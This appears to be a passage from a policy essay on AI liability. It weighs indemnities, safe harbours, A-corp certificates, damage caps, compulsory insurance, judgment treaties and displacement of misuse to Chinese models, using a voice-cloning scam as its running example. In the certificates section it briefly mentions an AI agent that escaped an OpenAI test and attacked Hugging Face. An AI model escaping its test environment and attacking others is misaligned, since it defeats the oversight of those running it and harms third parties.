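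That promise is often an indemnity, a contract to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. Since 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to defend business customers against some copyright claims over their models' output. Microsoft's promise applies only if the customer keeps certain safeguards on, so an indemnity can encourage customers to be careful as well as to buy. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, proposes a whole system built on such contracts. AI systems would negotiate terms for each customer, more generous for a florist than for a hospital, and developers that took part would gain protection from tort claims.

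The essay says the contracts could include compensation for bystanders. But as a reader pointed out in reply, the main dispute is over what a careless developer owes a stranger. Ruth has no contract with anyone in the chain except her phone company and her bank, and the Larkvoice group is very unlikely to negotiate one for her benefit.

### What a safe harbour should require

A safe harbour has the best outcome in the table, so its conditions are worth setting carefully. They can be fairly demanding, because the developer stays as long as its total cost is below $5 million, which leaves almost $3 million for duties beyond the original monitoring.

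Part of that could pay for identity checks on users of risky capabilities, such as copying a stranger's voice. Checking everyone would be simpler to write into law but would burden millions of harmless users, as the proposed identity rules for cloud companies would have done. The developer also needs to keep logs long enough for victims to complain. The Larkvoice group operated for eight weeks, so if logs were kept for only 30 days, the records of the first voices the group copied would have been deleted before the calls stopped. The developer should also have to hand over the relevant records promptly when a court or investigator asks for them.

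A developer could meet every condition of the safe harbour and still ignore a scam its own staff had noticed. To address this, the law could withdraw protection for misuse that a developer knows about and could have stopped. In the example, this would raise the developer's costs from $2 million to at most $4 million, and it would still stay. It would also keep looking for misuse, because if it stopped, it would lose the safe harbour and owe $10 million.

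Small developers have a different complaint, which is that spending $2 million on monitoring is a waste if their users would cause only $1 million of harm. *Hyperdimensional* proposes a compromise that answers this well. An industry or public body would set best practices, and companies that followed them would get protection from liability. A start-up could decline to follow them, accept liability and insure against it. The essay concedes that courts tend to weaken such protections over time. Another reader adds that American car makers already meet international safety standards for software and still get little protection in American courts. The protection would therefore have to be in a statute.

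Open-weight developers cannot log how their models are used, so a safe harbour that requires logging leaves them liable for the full $10 million. They would probably stop releasing models, including the speech model that helps patients who are losing their voices. A fairer safe harbour would give them separate conditions, based on the safety work they can do before release, though it would protect victims less.

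All of these versions also leave victims with $4 million of uncompensated harm. A safe harbour gets the developer to take precautions by excusing it from compensating victims if it does, so a legislature that adopts one should probably say who will compensate them instead.

### Tying an agent to a person

Identity checks at sign-up don't help much when an AI agent acts through several companies' models, as MJ Rathbun's operator arranged. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification, which the paper compares to a bank's know-your-customer checks, connects each action to a human responsible for the agent. "Thick" identification separates one agent from another, so that the law can penalise the one that caused the harm. This is difficult when agents can copy themselves, merge and vanish.

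One proposal is a new kind of company, the A-corp, that AI systems would run and identifiable humans would own. Each A-corp would have a digital certificate, and a contract or payment made without it would have no legal effect. The owners would give the certificate to a managing AI, which could pass limited permissions to others. A victim could trace any certified action to the owners, who might be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

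The A-corp would also own the money and computing power its agents need. If it had to pay damages, those agents would have fewer resources to pursue their goals, whatever those goals were. Arbel and colleagues expect managing AIs to take precautions for that reason and to share control only with agents that have the same goals.

Certificates suit agents that buy and sell, because those transactions need legal effect. Breaking into a server or publishing an insult does not, so the agent that escaped from OpenAI's test and attacked Hugging Face would have had no reason to present a certificate. Websites and hosts could refuse agents without certificates, much as American phone companies must refuse calls from carriers missing from the FCC's database. That would stop some abuse, but it would also shut out people who have good reasons to hide their names, unless a registry kept owners' names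 sealed until a court asked for them.

Identification also helps only when the obstacle is not knowing who the wrongdoer is. The owner on the register may still live abroad or be a penniless stand-in, and an A-corp with $500 in the bank has as little to lose as any other judgment-proof company. Requiring each A-corp to hold a minimum amount of money or insurance would help. Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary adoption to be enough, and a mandate would work only in countries that enforced it.

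### Caps and compulsory insurance

Developers often ask for a cap on damages. In the worked example, a cap at any level would not by itself get the developer both to stay and to monitor. Under the third rule, a cap of $4 million would keep the developer from leaving, but it would pay the $4 million and not monitor, because monitoring would cost another $2 million and save it nothing. A cap of $8 million would make monitoring worthwhile, but the developer would leave because staying and monitoring would cost it $6 million.

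A cap works better if only developers that monitor properly qualify for it. With a conditional cap of $2.5 million, monitoring and damages together cost the developer $4.5 million, so it monitors and stays. Victims receive $2.5 million, whereas they receive nothing under the full safe harbour. The conditional cap therefore seems better, although a legislature would need to know roughly what leaving costs, and developers have good reason to understate that cost.

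The simple example understates the case for liability caps in one respect, because it treats the harm as certain. A real developer may face a small chance of a catastrophe that causes damage worth many times the value of the company. Damages above the company's value cannot deter it any further, and a cap may let an insurer quote a price. But *Hyperdimensional* accepts that liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent such disasters, since managers tend not to think about them. It suggests pooled insurance like the nuclear industry's. American reactor owners must buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, pay into a common fund, and the law limits their liability beyond that.

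Compulsory insurance would require the subsidiary with $1 million to have cover for $10 million of harm before it could offer the model. If the insurer could inspect the subsidiary's monitoring, a fair premium would be about $4 million with monitoring and $10 million without, so the company would monitor. If the insurer could not inspect it, the premium would be the same either way, and the company would save $2 million by not monitoring.

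The practical objection to compulsory insurance is that insurers are now excluding AI harm from their policies, and if nobody sells the cover, requiring it would amount to a ban. EconoFact attributes insurers' caution to a lack of reliable data and the fear of enormous losses, and notes that cyber insurance had the same problem until more incidents provided data. Lawmakers could first make it compulsory to report AI incidents, then require a modest amount of cover and raise it as insurers learned to price the risk. The insurance requirement would still miss any foreign developer that ignored it, unless hosts and app stores had to refuse uninsured models.

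### Recovering from the wrongdoer

An intermediary that pays for someone else's wrong ought to be able to recover the money from that person. The law already allows this in many cases, and developers' terms often require business customers to cover claims that arise from the customers' own misuse. But this right is worth very little against someone who is out of reach.

A right to recover damages from the wrongdoer need not be worth much to change the developer's decision. Under the third rule, monitoring costs $6 million, of which $4 million is damages. If the developer could recover more than a quarter of those damages, its cost would fall below $5 million and it would stay. A quarter is optimistic for anonymous scammers, but wrongdoers are sometimes caught, as the arrests in Dubai showed, and some leave money with an app store or card processor. The right also gives the developer a reason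 to monitor, since without logs it does not know whom to sue. Legislators should let victims collect first, or the developer might take money that would otherwise have gone to victims who are still unpaid.

The main treaty that could help with defendants abroad is the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, which requires its members to enforce many of each other's civil judgments. The European Union and Britain have joined. The United States signed in 2022 but does not seem to have ratified it, and China does not appear to have signed.

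Joining the convention would do little for Ruth. For wrongs between strangers, it mainly covers physical injury and damage to tangible property, and generally only if the wrongdoer acted in the country whose court gave the judgment. Ruth lost money, and the group acted abroad. The convention also excludes defamation, privacy and intellectual property, which account for many claims over AI. It does not cover regulators' fines either, so it would not help Ofcom collect from 4chan.

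A broader treaty would most affect companies with assets. The Larkvoice group would stay hidden whatever governments signed, but a developer choosing where to put its headquarters would have fewer places to go. If the treaty raised the cost of leaving from $5 million to $7 million, the developer in the table would stay and monitor. A single country willing to act as a haven could undermine the treaty, though it would also have to offer chips, staff and access to customers. Countries would object to enforcing judgments that conflict with their own free-speech rules, as the United States already does with foreign defamation awards, so a treaty would probably need an exception for such judgments.

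### Do burdens on reachable developers help unreachable rivals?

Critics say that liability punishes developers that obey court orders and sends their customers to developers that do not. Recent figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, make this a serious worry. According to 凤凰网's *扛不住了，从4.5%到46%，美企正在悄悄倒向中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays CNBC, Chinese models handled as little as 4.5% of American companies' traffic there in the first half of 2025. Their weekly share stayed above 30% from February 2026 and reached 46%. The June order strengthens the critics' case, because officials could have Fable 5 switched off in an evening, but nobody could have done that to a Chinese model already running on thousands of private machines.

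Customers who switch to Chinese models say they do it because of price. Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Lindy, an American start-up with 25 employees, moved from Claude to a DeepSeek model in June and said its costs fell by about 95%. Ruwitch (2026), in *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*, also describes companies that switched to save money. If an American model does a job for $10 and a Chinese one does it for $1 to $4, liability that adds 50 cents to the American price will not make many of the remaining customers switch, though it could move a few who were already close to switching.

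Traffic figures also exaggerate the shift, because cheap models account for much of the use but little of the spending. 凤凰网's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026) reports a survey of nearly 400 corporate AI buyers by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. Chinese models received 89% of the companies' spending on open models, but open models made up only 4% of their total model spending, so the Chinese share of the total was under 4%. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, Kulp (2026) likewise found that many companies were experimenting with open-weight models but few were using them at scale.

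Being reachable can help a developer sell its models. *Hyperdimensional* quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that nobody can deploy such systems until someone indemnifies them. A hospital may pay more for a model whose developer will defend the hospital in court, but the criminals who matter most here don't have that preference.

What AI developers have reason to do depends mainly on how much misuse would move to other models. In the worked example, monitoring costs $2 million and prevents $6 million of harm, so it is still worth its cost if less than two thirds of that harm moves. Displacement lowered the optimal liability in Hua and Spier's analysis for the same reason. Nearly all voice-cloning misuse might move, since a free model on a home computer can clone voices. Less misuse of a model that finds new software flaws would move at first, because the Chinese alternatives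 are reportedly six to nine months behind, and defenders can use that time to fix the flaws the stronger model finds. When misuse moves, the evidence of it moves too, as the FBI found after Backpage closed.

Legislators can reduce the advantage of rival developers who are out of reach by placing liability on the companies that provide their models locally. An American company that runs DeepSeek for its customers is as easy to sue as one that runs Claude, and Europe's rules on importers and rebranded models already work roughly this way. The local company will object, with some justification, that it cannot inspect how a foreign developer trained the model, but like the importer of Ana's heater, it can choose a different supplier.
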